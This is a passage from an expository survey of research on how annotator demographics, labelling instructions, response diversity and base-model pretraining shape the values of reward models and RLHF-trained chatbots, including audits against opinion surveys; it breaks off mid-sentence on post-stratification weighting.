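The same people can also give different labels when the instructions change. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed with one another 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, and they also agreed more with the researchers. A developer can therefore raise agreement somewhat by asking clearer questions, without dismissing any annotators.

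Instructions can also affect the finished chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knows. At Anthropic, the selected workers received extra suggestions through Slack, such as encouraging the model to admit that it is an AI, so any difference between their labels and other workers' could come from the selection or the suggestions.

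Of these comparisons, Xu and Malkin's comes closest to isolating the effect of the platform, and the TikTok study comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise. Neither used preference labels. MultiPref has preference labels from two groups on the same pairs, but too few per pair to separate the effect of expertise from chance.

Evidence on volunteers is weaker still, since Chatbot Arena's visitors and PRISM's paid participants wrote different prompts. A proper test would have several paid workers, several experts and several volunteers label each pair under the same instructions. Published data rarely allow even a partial version of this test. Jha had to leave out HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset for training reward models, because it contains only combined scores and doesn't record who gave them.

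## Does training on one group's labels produce a different model?

The comparisons of platforms and experts covered only the labels. To measure how the annotator pool affects a model, researchers have to train separate models on different groups' labels, which is the experiment Kirk and colleagues considered ideal.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The responses came at random from a single pool of 1,761, so only chance could give one group a milder set than another.

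All the prompts were related to gender, and many were hostile. One asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A chatbot without safety filters wrote the responses, sometimes under an instruction to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. The responses therefore varied far more than a commercial chatbot's usually do.

### Small differences between groups

The groups rated the responses somewhat differently. Men rated them "18% less toxic" than women did, a figure that refers to odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance. If a liberal had a 50% chance of calling a response emotionally aware, a conservative would have about a 56% chance. If a White participant had a 50% chance of calling it emotionally aware, a Black participant would have about a 59% chance. Living in Germany rather than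 the United States made no clear difference to any of the five ratings.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1 and labeled it as emotionally aware or not.

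| Labels from | Compared with labels from | Quality | Difference, averaged over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

A difference of 0.049 means that about 5 more responses in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, and replacing men's labels with women's changed toxicity by about a seventh as much. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For example, the models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware.

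Black and conservative participants gave the responses higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their labels scored lower on that quality. One reason this can happen is that DPO learns from comparisons between responses. If a group adds half a point to every rating, its ranking of the responses stays the same, and so does what the model learns. The groups must have ranked some responses differently, or ranked them with different amounts of random error.

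It is also hard to say which models were better. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness, and Black participants may recognize that quality in other kinds of response. A model trained on their labels could then score lower with the judge even if it were more emotionally aware by their standard. Ali and colleagues checked the judge against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't show whether the participants would have agreed with the judge. They did not ask the groups to rate the finished models, the step in the ideal experiment that would have settled the question.

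All seven models learned from the same people, so their consistency is limited evidence that other annotators would produce the same result. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five responses, so the comparison by race used at most 690 ratings per group. If those 138 people had unusual tastes, all seven models would have learned them. The statistical tests account for variation among the models and their responses, but not for the chance that another 138 people would have rated differently. Training models on random halves of one group would have shown how large a difference chance alone produces.

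Members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement on toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, including some who gave the same rating for all five qualities, which may have changed the groups.

The experiment did not include a separate reward model. In theory DPO follows the same Borda rule, but the training method matters in practice. When Ali and colleagues trained on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement-learning method that turned the same ratings into rewards lowered it by only 0.020. The 0.035 difference between models trained on women's and men's labels with DPO might therefore be much smaller with another method.

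### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Most responses had about three raters, and on about 85% of them the raters did not all choose the same point on the scale. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling such disagreement in toxicity ratings. The number of labels in the table follows from the size of the dataset.

| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
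| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take only the first rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's labels. In this experiment, how the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than which group supplied them. The rating scale also made a larger difference than gender. When Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no and dropped the neutral ones, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

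They conclude that disagreement carries a useful safety signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The table supports a simpler explanation, which is that majority voting discards how divided the annotators were. Averaging keeps that information, and although it also hides who disagreed and leaves no more labels than majority voting does, it worked almost as well as keeping every label. Majority voting did hardly better than asking one person.

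With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so if three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, the "majority" label is just one person's rating. Averaging uses all three ratings and gives 2.7, which rounds to 3. Much of the loss under majority vote may therefore come from discarding information at random, rather than from outvoting a minority. With 30 raters per response, ties would be rarer and the two effects easier to separate.

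The unanimous condition is the hardest to interpret. It kept only about 15% of the responses, so its weak result could come from the small amount of data, the loss of the contested responses, or both. For a fair comparison, the other methods should also have been trained on 260 labels.

### Predicting another group better than one's own

Training on different groups' labels can produce different models, but each model is not necessarily the best one for the group whose labels it learned from. Lerner and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderator should treat two similar comments alike, then trained a separate classifier on each group's labels, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. These classifiers predict an answer, whereas a reward model scores a response, but both learn from people's judgments and can then be used in place of them.

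The classifiers learned to predict what annotators thought the average American would say, not the annotators' own opinions. Lerner and colleagues had chosen their 1,500 pairs of comments because earlier annotators disagreed about them, and classifiers trained on those pairs alone did barely better than chance. The researchers therefore added several thousand easier pairs from an older dataset. Most of that dataset recorded only annotators' guesses about the average American, so the researchers used those guesses throughout.

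They trained each classifier 20 times on different random splits of the data. Then they measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two possible answers so that guessing scores 50%.

| Labels to predict | Classifier trained on the same group | Classifier trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Non-White annotators' | 55.6% | 58.4% |
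| White annotators' | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

Only White annotators and people under 38 had their labels predicted better by a classifier trained on their own group. The differences for women and men were within the margins of error, but the classifier trained on White annotators predicted non-White annotators' labels clearly better than the one trained on non-White annotators did. The classifiers trained on Democrats, Republicans and independents were about equally accurate, and all three predicted independents' labels best.

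On a test set with labels from everyone, the paired classifiers still differed significantly in accuracy by gender, race and age. This doesn't necessarily mean that they learned different preferences, since one classifier in a pair might just have been trained on more or cleaner labels.

A little arithmetic shows how a group's own labels can produce the worse model. Suppose two groups give opposite answers on a share $d$ of the questions, and a classifier trained on one group predicts that group's answers with accuracy $a$. If its mistakes are equally common on all questions, its accuracy for the other group is

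$$(1-d)\,a+d\,(1-a)=a-d\,(2a-1)$$

The second term on the left covers the questions on which the groups differ, where a classifier that is right for one group is wrong for the other. Suppose the groups differ on 10% of questions. A large group's labels might produce a classifier that is 80% accurate for that group, while a small group's labels might produce one that is 70% accurate for the small group. If the large group's classifier is equally accurate on the questions where the groups differ and the questions where they agree, it is 74% accurate for the small group, 4 points better than the small group's own classifier. The two classifiers are different, but in this example the benefit of more data outweighs the disagreement between the groups.

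This fits the table fairly well. In the combined data, White annotators outnumbered the others two to one, and annotators under 38 slightly outnumbered older ones. In both cases, the classifier trained on the larger group's labels was better for everyone. Lerner and colleagues mention dataset size and disagreement within groups as possible causes but don't settle on one. The question probably narrowed the differences between groups too, since everyone was guessing the views of the same average American.

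A classifier trained on everyone's labels predicted non-White annotators' labels better (57.4%) than one trained only on their own. A small group may therefore gain little from having its own reward model, and a developer may first need many more labels from the group to represent it well.

### One vote for each group

An ordinary classifier counts every label equally, so large groups dominate. To give the groups more equal influence, Lerner and colleagues also gave the classifier trained on each group's labels one vote and used the majority's answer. Women's and men's labels then had equal weight, as did White and non-White annotators' labels.

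They compared this ensemble with a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. The ensemble was significantly more accurate for eight of the nine broad groups, all except people under 38. They also divided the annotators into 24 narrower groups, such as White Democratic women aged 38 and over. The ensemble did significantly better for nine of these, and the single classifier did significantly better for none.

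The gain may come from combining classifiers rather than from weighting groups equally. Combining several classifiers usually improves accuracy whatever they have learned, because their random mistakes partly cancel out, and Lerner and colleagues compared many classifiers with one. If equal weighting had caused the gain, accuracy should have risen most for the groups that the single classifier underweighted. But it rose more for White annotators (5.4 points) than for non-White ones (4.0 points). The largest gain, about 10 points, was for non-White Republican women aged 38 and over, a group of five people. An ensemble of classifiers trained on random samples of all the annotators would have been a better comparison than a single classifier.

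### When the responses are too alike

Annotators' labels can only reflect differences between the responses they see, however well a developer chooses the annotators. For example, if a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, religious annotators might prefer a response that mentions faith, and secular annotators one that does not. If both responses are secular, the two groups cannot express that disagreement.

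In terms of the score, let $s(a)$ be how spiritual response $a$ is, $w$ how much a pool values that, and $q(a)$ everything else about the response. The score is then $r(a)=q(a)+w\,s(a)$, and the labels depend on the difference

$$r(a)-r(b)=q(a)-q(b)+w\,\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)$$

When the two responses are equally spiritual, the last term is zero, and $w$ has no effect on the labels. A pool with a strongly positive $w$ would therefore supply the same labels as one with a strongly negative $w$, and train the same reward model, no matter how many of these comparisons were collected.

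A few contrasting pairs provide some information, but other comparisons dilute it. Suppose 90% of one annotator pool and 10% of another prefer spiritual responses to secular ones. If only one comparison in 20 offers that choice, the first pool will pick a spiritual response over a secular one only about 4 more times per 100 comparisons than the second.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* examines how often this problem arises in practice. Its researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. Some were more traditional and others more secular. Some emphasized economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values, while others emphasized self-expression.

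In every country, people's preferences spread widely around a balanced middle. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they all leaned toward secular and self-expressive responses, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. (The main analysis leaves out cases where people picked an ordinary response from a Llama model, which may exaggerate the mismatch somewhat.)

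Developers often produce the responses for a comparison by running one model several times independently. On average across the models, a set of four such responses included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time and one that reflected survival values 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably raise these rates, because a model can phrase the same view in many ways.

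To solve this, the researchers had one model write all four responses together and told it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of response makes another of the same type less likely. The method raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction did not mention traditional or survival values.

They then tested whether the new responses made preferences easier to learn. They paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: PRISM's original ones from 21 models, independent responses from a single Llama model, and responses that the same Llama model had written together. A judge based on GPT-4o chose whichever response was closer to a given value, such as tradition, in effect simulating an annotator who cared only about that value.

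Models trained on either of the first two sets beat their untrained versions on that value only slightly more often than chance. Models trained on the third set won around 70–90% of the time. The result held for several training methods, including DPO. Even a simulated pool with extreme and fairly consistent preferences can therefore have almost no effect on a model when the responses it labels are too alike. The same judge supplied the labels and measured the outcome, so the win rates do not show how people would rate the models.

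Ali and colleagues instructed their chatbot to answer from several perspectives, which gave its responses some of this variety. This may partly explain why they could detect differences between groups, which might have been smaller with ordinary responses.

More varied responses also change what a reward model estimates. Adding more traditional responses can change how the others are ranked, as response C did in the earlier example. The developer decides which values the responses should vary on, and annotators cannot express preferences about any other values.

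### Labels from different countries

If annotators' nationality affected a model's answers on topics they hadn't labeled, developers might give the model a country's opinions without noticing. Researchers at Stanford tested this by using DPO to train four copies of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on PRISM's ratings. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of responses rated by participants in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. All the pairs came from PRISM's unguided conversations, not from those about values or controversial subjects.

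The researchers then gave the models questions from international opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people in each country. They found no reliable sign that training on a country's labels moved a model's answers closer to those of people there. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, every model scored between 0.70 and 0.75 for every country.

All four models matched American and British opinion best, including the two trained on Chilean and Mexican labels. This pattern probably comes from the model they all started from. It would explain why the American and British models scored about 0.02 higher on their own countries than their average elsewhere, while the Chilean and Mexican models scored lower at home. The British model also matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

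The two models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons, and the British model used more question marks. But only 3 of 22 features differed reliably, and software trained on all 22 identified which model wrote a text 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two training runs on labels from the same country might also differ in punctuation, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

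This result is weak evidence that national preferences never carry over. The model was tiny, it was trained on few labels, and the responses were PRISM's originals, from which models could barely learn even a simulated annotator's values. The result does suggest that a few hundred labels on neutral subjects are unlikely to give a model a country's political opinions.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for teaching reward models national preferences. It starts from an existing reward model and trains a separate version for each of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, on that country's PRISM labels. One variant first uses the existing model to select the labels that are specific to the country, so that preferences shared everywhere don't dominate the training.

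Evidence that effects differ by location comes from finished models. A 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, cited in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), found that preference training changed language models' performance by different amounts for different parts of the world. Li, Fang and colleagues measured how often nine existing reward models ranked pairs of responses as PRISM's participants had. The gap between the regions with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points across the models, and the differences by region were statistically significant for eight of the nine.

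Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of annotators around the world may be the cause, but they did not test this by training models on different pools, and there are other explanations. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so people in some regions may have raised subjects on which reward models do worse for everyone. Some groups' ratings may also be harder to predict no matter who supplies the training labels, just as all of Lerner and colleagues' political classifiers did better on independents. The gap between the highest and lowest of ten regions will also be larger than a typical gap between two regions, especially when some regions have few participants.

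Two of the reward models allow a slightly closer comparison because they share a base model and differ in their preference data. The gap between regions was 8.1 points for one and 5.1 for the other. The preference data probably contributed to that difference, but the datasets may have differed in prompts, responses and labeling methods as well as annotators.

Gaps between groups can also change when the annotators stay the same. Li, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, and fine-tuned two reward models to score these answers more equally. In one model, the average gap across nine traits, including region, fell from 5.5 points to 3.1. But its score on a test of difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 84.9 to 73.9. Part of the narrowing could therefore come from lower accuracy, since a reward model that scored at random would agree with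 every group about half the time.

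## Do finished reward models reflect their annotators?

Developers disclose little about who labels their data, but anyone can download an open reward model and score responses with it. Researchers have tested finished models on survey questions and looked for the groups of people whose answers each model matches best. If a match showed who labeled the data, an outsider could describe an annotator pool that the developer had kept private.

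### From scores to a distribution of opinions

A survey gives the share of a group that chose each answer, while a reward model gives each answer a score. To compare them, an auditor pairs the question with each possible answer in turn, records the scores, and converts them into shares:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is one of its answers, and the sum runs over all the answers. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

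The auditor then measures how far these shares are from a group's. If the answers have a natural order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", a common choice is the Wasserstein distance $W$. It is the smallest amount of share that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. With $N$ answers, the distance can't exceed $N-1$, so the agreement over $n$ questions is

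$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_{\text{model}}(q),D_{\text{group}}(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

where each $D$ stands for a distribution of answers. A value of 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers to a question, in order. Three invented reward models score the same answers:

| Scores of the four answers | Shares they imply | Agreement with the group |
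|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 53%, 20%, 20%, 7% | 0.94 |
| 4, 2, 2, 0 | 78%, 10%, 10%, 1% | 0.79 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% each | 0.83 |

The first two models rank the answers identically, but doubling the scores makes the shares much more lopsided. The second model agrees with the group less than the third does, even though the third has no ranking. Agreement therefore depends on how widely a model spreads its scores as well as on which answer it ranks first. The spread matters less when a developer trains a chatbot, because doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting version cancels out doubled scores.

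### Audits of language models

The method began with language models, which directly give a probability for each answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups, using OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Models with only pretraining were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models further trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people.

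The second pattern resembles the young, mostly college-educated contractors behind InstructGPT. But Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't conclude their method recovers who the annotators were, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or annotators used for its production models. The differences between groups were also small. One of these models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.708 for agreement with people earning $100,000 or more and 0.692 with those earning less than $30,000. For most questions it gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, which lowered its agreement with nearly everyone, much as doubling the scores did in the example.

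Two later audits covered countries beyond the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found that an Anthropic model's answers were closest to opinion in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models before and after chatbot training and found that the training increased the models' agreement with American opinion relative to their agreement with opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria.

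Ryan and colleagues also examined Starling, an open reward model. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling score 181 countries as answers to each. For about 20 countries, they compared the resulting ranking with how favorably Americans viewed them in Gallup polls. The correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

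OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for Starling's training data, so no pool of American annotators compared the responses. American views could still have reached Starling through the text and human feedback that shaped GPT-4, or through Starling's own base model.

### Seven open reward models

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), the broadest audit of reward models, tested Starling and six others during 2024. Agreement with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model that the open-source project OpenAssistant built on a version of the language model Pythia with about 7 billion parameters. A second OpenAssistant reward model, built on a smaller version of Pythia, scored 0.833. Agreement depended mostly on the reward model and much less on which group of people Elle compared it with.

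Some of this range may come from how widely each model spreads its scores. PRISM also fits the method poorly, because a distribution of opinions requires many people to answer the same question, and PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Elle argues that the order of the groups matters more than the level of agreement, since training a chatbot depends on which responses score higher.

That order was fairly similar across the seven models on 493 questions from OpinionQA, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings of the groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with very strong political views and members of some religions ranked low.

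The models' agreement on the order of the groups varied by trait, with a correlation of 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party, 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. Citizenship has only two groups, so the correlation between any two models is either 1 or −1. An average of 0.05 among seven models means that five matched one group better and two matched the other. The models agreed less on PRISM, where correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the trait.

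Elle also tested the models on questions that invite stereotypes, including some where the text doesn't give the answer, so "unknown" is correct. Beaver never scored "unknown" highest, while the smaller Pythia model tended to score it highest. Describing a group in the prompt, such as with an instruction to answer as a woman would, had small effects and did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Developers therefore can't rely on a short instruction to make up for a group missing from the annotator pool.

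### Matching a group without its labels

At least three of the seven reward models learned partly or entirely from AI-generated data. Starling's labels came from GPT-4. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a training mix for UltraRM of 749,702 comparisons, including 340,025 (45%) from a dataset that GPT-4 labeled. The rest included Anthropic's early helpfulness data and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The page for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base* lists two OpenAI comparison datasets and a synthetic one.

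Starling's training labels came from GPT-4, which has no home region or level of schooling, so the model's match with less-educated Southerners can't describe its annotators. The models also rank the groups in a similar order even though they learned from different mixtures of labels. The cause is therefore probably something they share, such as similar pretraining data or the audit method itself, rather than their annotators.

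Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a fault in the method that could produce such a pattern. They gave 43 language models questions from a US census survey and averaged the results over different answer orders, because many models favor whichever answer is labeled A. The averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whether or not the public's were, especially for models with only pretraining. As a result, models seemed to match the groups of people whose answers were most evenly spread.

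The third reward model in the table, for example, scores every answer equally. Its agreement with the group that answered 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% is 0.83, but its agreement with a group that answered 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% would be 0.65. An auditor might conclude that the model represents the first group better, even though its scores don't favor any answer.

In the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used, low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave more evenly spread answers than other income, political, and religious groups. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, gave some of the least evenly spread answers. Elle's results for income and political views fit the same explanation. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested language models rather than reward models, whose scores might be less even. Future audits could check whether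 the explanation holds for reward models by including a dummy model that scores every answer equally. If the dummy put the groups in the same order as the real models did, that order would not be evidence of the real models' values.

Survey questions also differ from the comparisons annotators make. Someone who chose between two replies about a family argument never said whether demographic change is "a somewhat good thing". An audit based on survey questions can therefore miss a real effect of the annotator pool, such as the small differences Ali and colleagues found when they trained models on different groups' labels. To find such effects, an auditor would need to score responses similar to those the annotators compared, and have several groups judge the same responses.

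### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a different kind of audit to study the influence of the base model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the response, and ranked the tokens by score. Because this method tries every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring single-token responses.

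To connect the rankings to values, they used word lists that psychologists had compiled and tested. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Another covers communion, meaning relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

They studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. To keep the computation manageable, they limited this test to words from the lists and used 54 versions of the question. When the question was about the best or greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, and they reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A general tendency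 to score words like "love" highly would not have produced that reversal.

Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

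This comparison can't show that the base model is responsible, because most of the ten reward models differ in other ways. For example, three of the four built on Gemma have 27 billion parameters, while none of those built on Llama has more than 8 billion. But the developer Skywork built one reward model on Gemma and another on Llama, using the same preference data. In an earlier study, Christian and several of the same colleagues found that the highest-scoring responses to the "greatest thing" question were versions of "love" for the Gemma-based model and "freedom" for the Llama-based one.

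### The same difference before reward training

If the difference comes from the base models, it should already be present before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assigned to the same one-word answers. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and again the pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The difference appeared both in the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and in those that were only pretrained.

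The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. They compared probabilities as DPO does when it scores responses, since this method works for any two language models. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, then $\ln q-\ln p$ is, up to a scaling factor and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

But the raw difference can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a token a one-in-a-trillion chance and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability:

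$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q-\ln p)$$

The junk token's score then falls to almost zero. A word that Gemma gives 50% and Llama gives 10% scores −0.48. As a check, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure identified all ten.

They then compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion, in every pairing. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings, and "love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap generally grew with model size.

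### Two base models, one set of labels

For the most controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference labels, loss and training settings for both. They used one dataset from Skywork, with about 77,000 comparisons, and four subsets of another collection, Unified Feedback, with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. They saved a copy of each model after every 1,000 training steps and tested it with the "greatest thing" question.

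On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model gradually ranked agency words higher and the Llama-based one ranked communion words higher. After about a third of the training, continuing on the same labels no longer narrowed the gap, and it never closed. Training on more labels did narrow it. With roughly 100,000 comparisons, the two base models produced similar rankings. It made little difference which of the two collections the labels came from.

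The algebra of the loss suggests why the base model's influence can last. In the earlier formula $r(a)=q(a)+w\,s(a)$, let $s(a)$ now measure how much a response emphasizes freedom instead of spirituality, and let $w$ be the weight the reward model gives it. If annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and the model predicts this with probability $P$, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-(1-P)\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)$$

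When both responses emphasize freedom equally, the slope is zero and the comparison leaves $w$ at its base-model value. Most preference data probably contain few comparisons between a response that emphasizes freedom and one that emphasizes love, so a small dataset would change $w$ little. In a real network, $w$ is not a separate parameter, and other comparisons can shift it indirectly.

This would also fit what happened when developers trained a chatbot with Starling. Starling ranked countries much as Americans did, but Ryan and colleagues found that the chatbot's ranking still resembled those of other chatbots with the same base model. They concluded that if questions about countries don't come up during training, the reward model has no effect on how the chatbot answers them.

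### Does the base model fix a reward model's values?

About 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, so "fixes" is too strong a word for the base model's effect. Anthropic's first helpfulness and harmlessness dataset was larger than that. However, the figure comes from small models and two kinds of value. Larger base models differed more, so they may need more comparisons.

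Two results show a more persistent influence from the base model. When Christian and colleagues added reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, these ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based ones did. On the Skywork data the gap did not narrow during training, and it remained after 106,000 comparisons from the other collection. In the second result, two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after their developers had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their training included an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too, so we can't conclude from this pair that 630,000 ordinary comparisons would leave the same gap.

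Christian and colleagues cite some support from a 2026 study by Murthy and colleagues of how language models trade off competing values. That study also found that the choice of base model had a lasting effect, and that the gaps narrowed during training but did not close.

The evidence from Starling is less favorable to inheritance. Starling's country ranking had little in common with that of any language model Ryan and colleagues tested, Llama or Mistral. GPT-4's labels may have introduced preferences that the base model lacked. However, Starling's ranking was based on its scores, while each language model's was based on how predictable the sentence was to that model.

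The controlled experiments also lack a human benchmark. Nobody asked the people behind the Skywork or Unified Feedback labels whether they valued freedom above love. When the gap between two reward models closes, the base model has stopped making a difference, but the scores may still not match the annotators' values, because both models could be wrong in the same way.

Annotators had also influenced the starting models. The researchers began with versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already tuned to follow instructions. The versions with only pretraining differed in the same direction, so the difference began before that tuning, but the tuning could have changed its size. A developer who builds a reward model on a finished chatbot may therefore inherit preferences from annotators someone else recruited earlier.

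It is reasonable to conclude that a reward model starts with values from its base model, and that labels change these values only as far as the comparisons bear on them. The annotators' preferences probably dominate on common questions of helpfulness or tone, where there are many thousands of relevant comparisons. On subjects the comparisons rarely cover, the scores may depend mainly on the base model.

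### When an AI model supplies the labels

When an AI model supplies every label, the reward model learns the AI model's preferences instead of an annotator pool's. The AI model's preferences depend on its training and its instructions.

In constitutional AI, those instructions are written principles, so whoever writes them takes over part of the annotators' role. Anthropic trained the model that Durmus and colleagues audited to be helpful using judgments from people, mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. It used principles to train the model for honesty and harmlessness. Some of these principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

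The model's answers were still closest to opinion in the US and similar countries, which suggests that including a few principles about other perspectives doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect them. But the researchers did not compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without the principles, which might have been even closer to American opinion. They did vary the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This is consistent with a lasting influence from the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly in English, although the audit can't separate that influence from the effect of the feedback training.

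A model may differ sharply on particular questions even from the country it matches best on average. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. A labeler with preferences this lopsided would nearly always pick the same side, so its labels, however many were collected, would hide a disagreement that a mixed pool of people would reveal.

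A developer might try to restore the variety by asking the AI model to answer as different people would. Durmus and colleagues tested this by asking a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42.1% acceptable. If annotators chose between those two answers in these proportions, a reward model trained on the simulated labels would score "unacceptable" 5.0 points higher than "acceptable", while one trained on real Russians' labels would score "acceptable" 0.3 points higher.

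## Can weighting make a pool stand for a population, and for which one?

The simulated labels missed real Russian opinion by a wide margin. A developer with labels from even a few real Russians could count those labels more heavily instead. Pollsters have long done this with post-stratification: they divide a sample into groups, such as age bands or regions, and weight the groups so that their shares match those in the population. Everyone in group $s$ gets the weight

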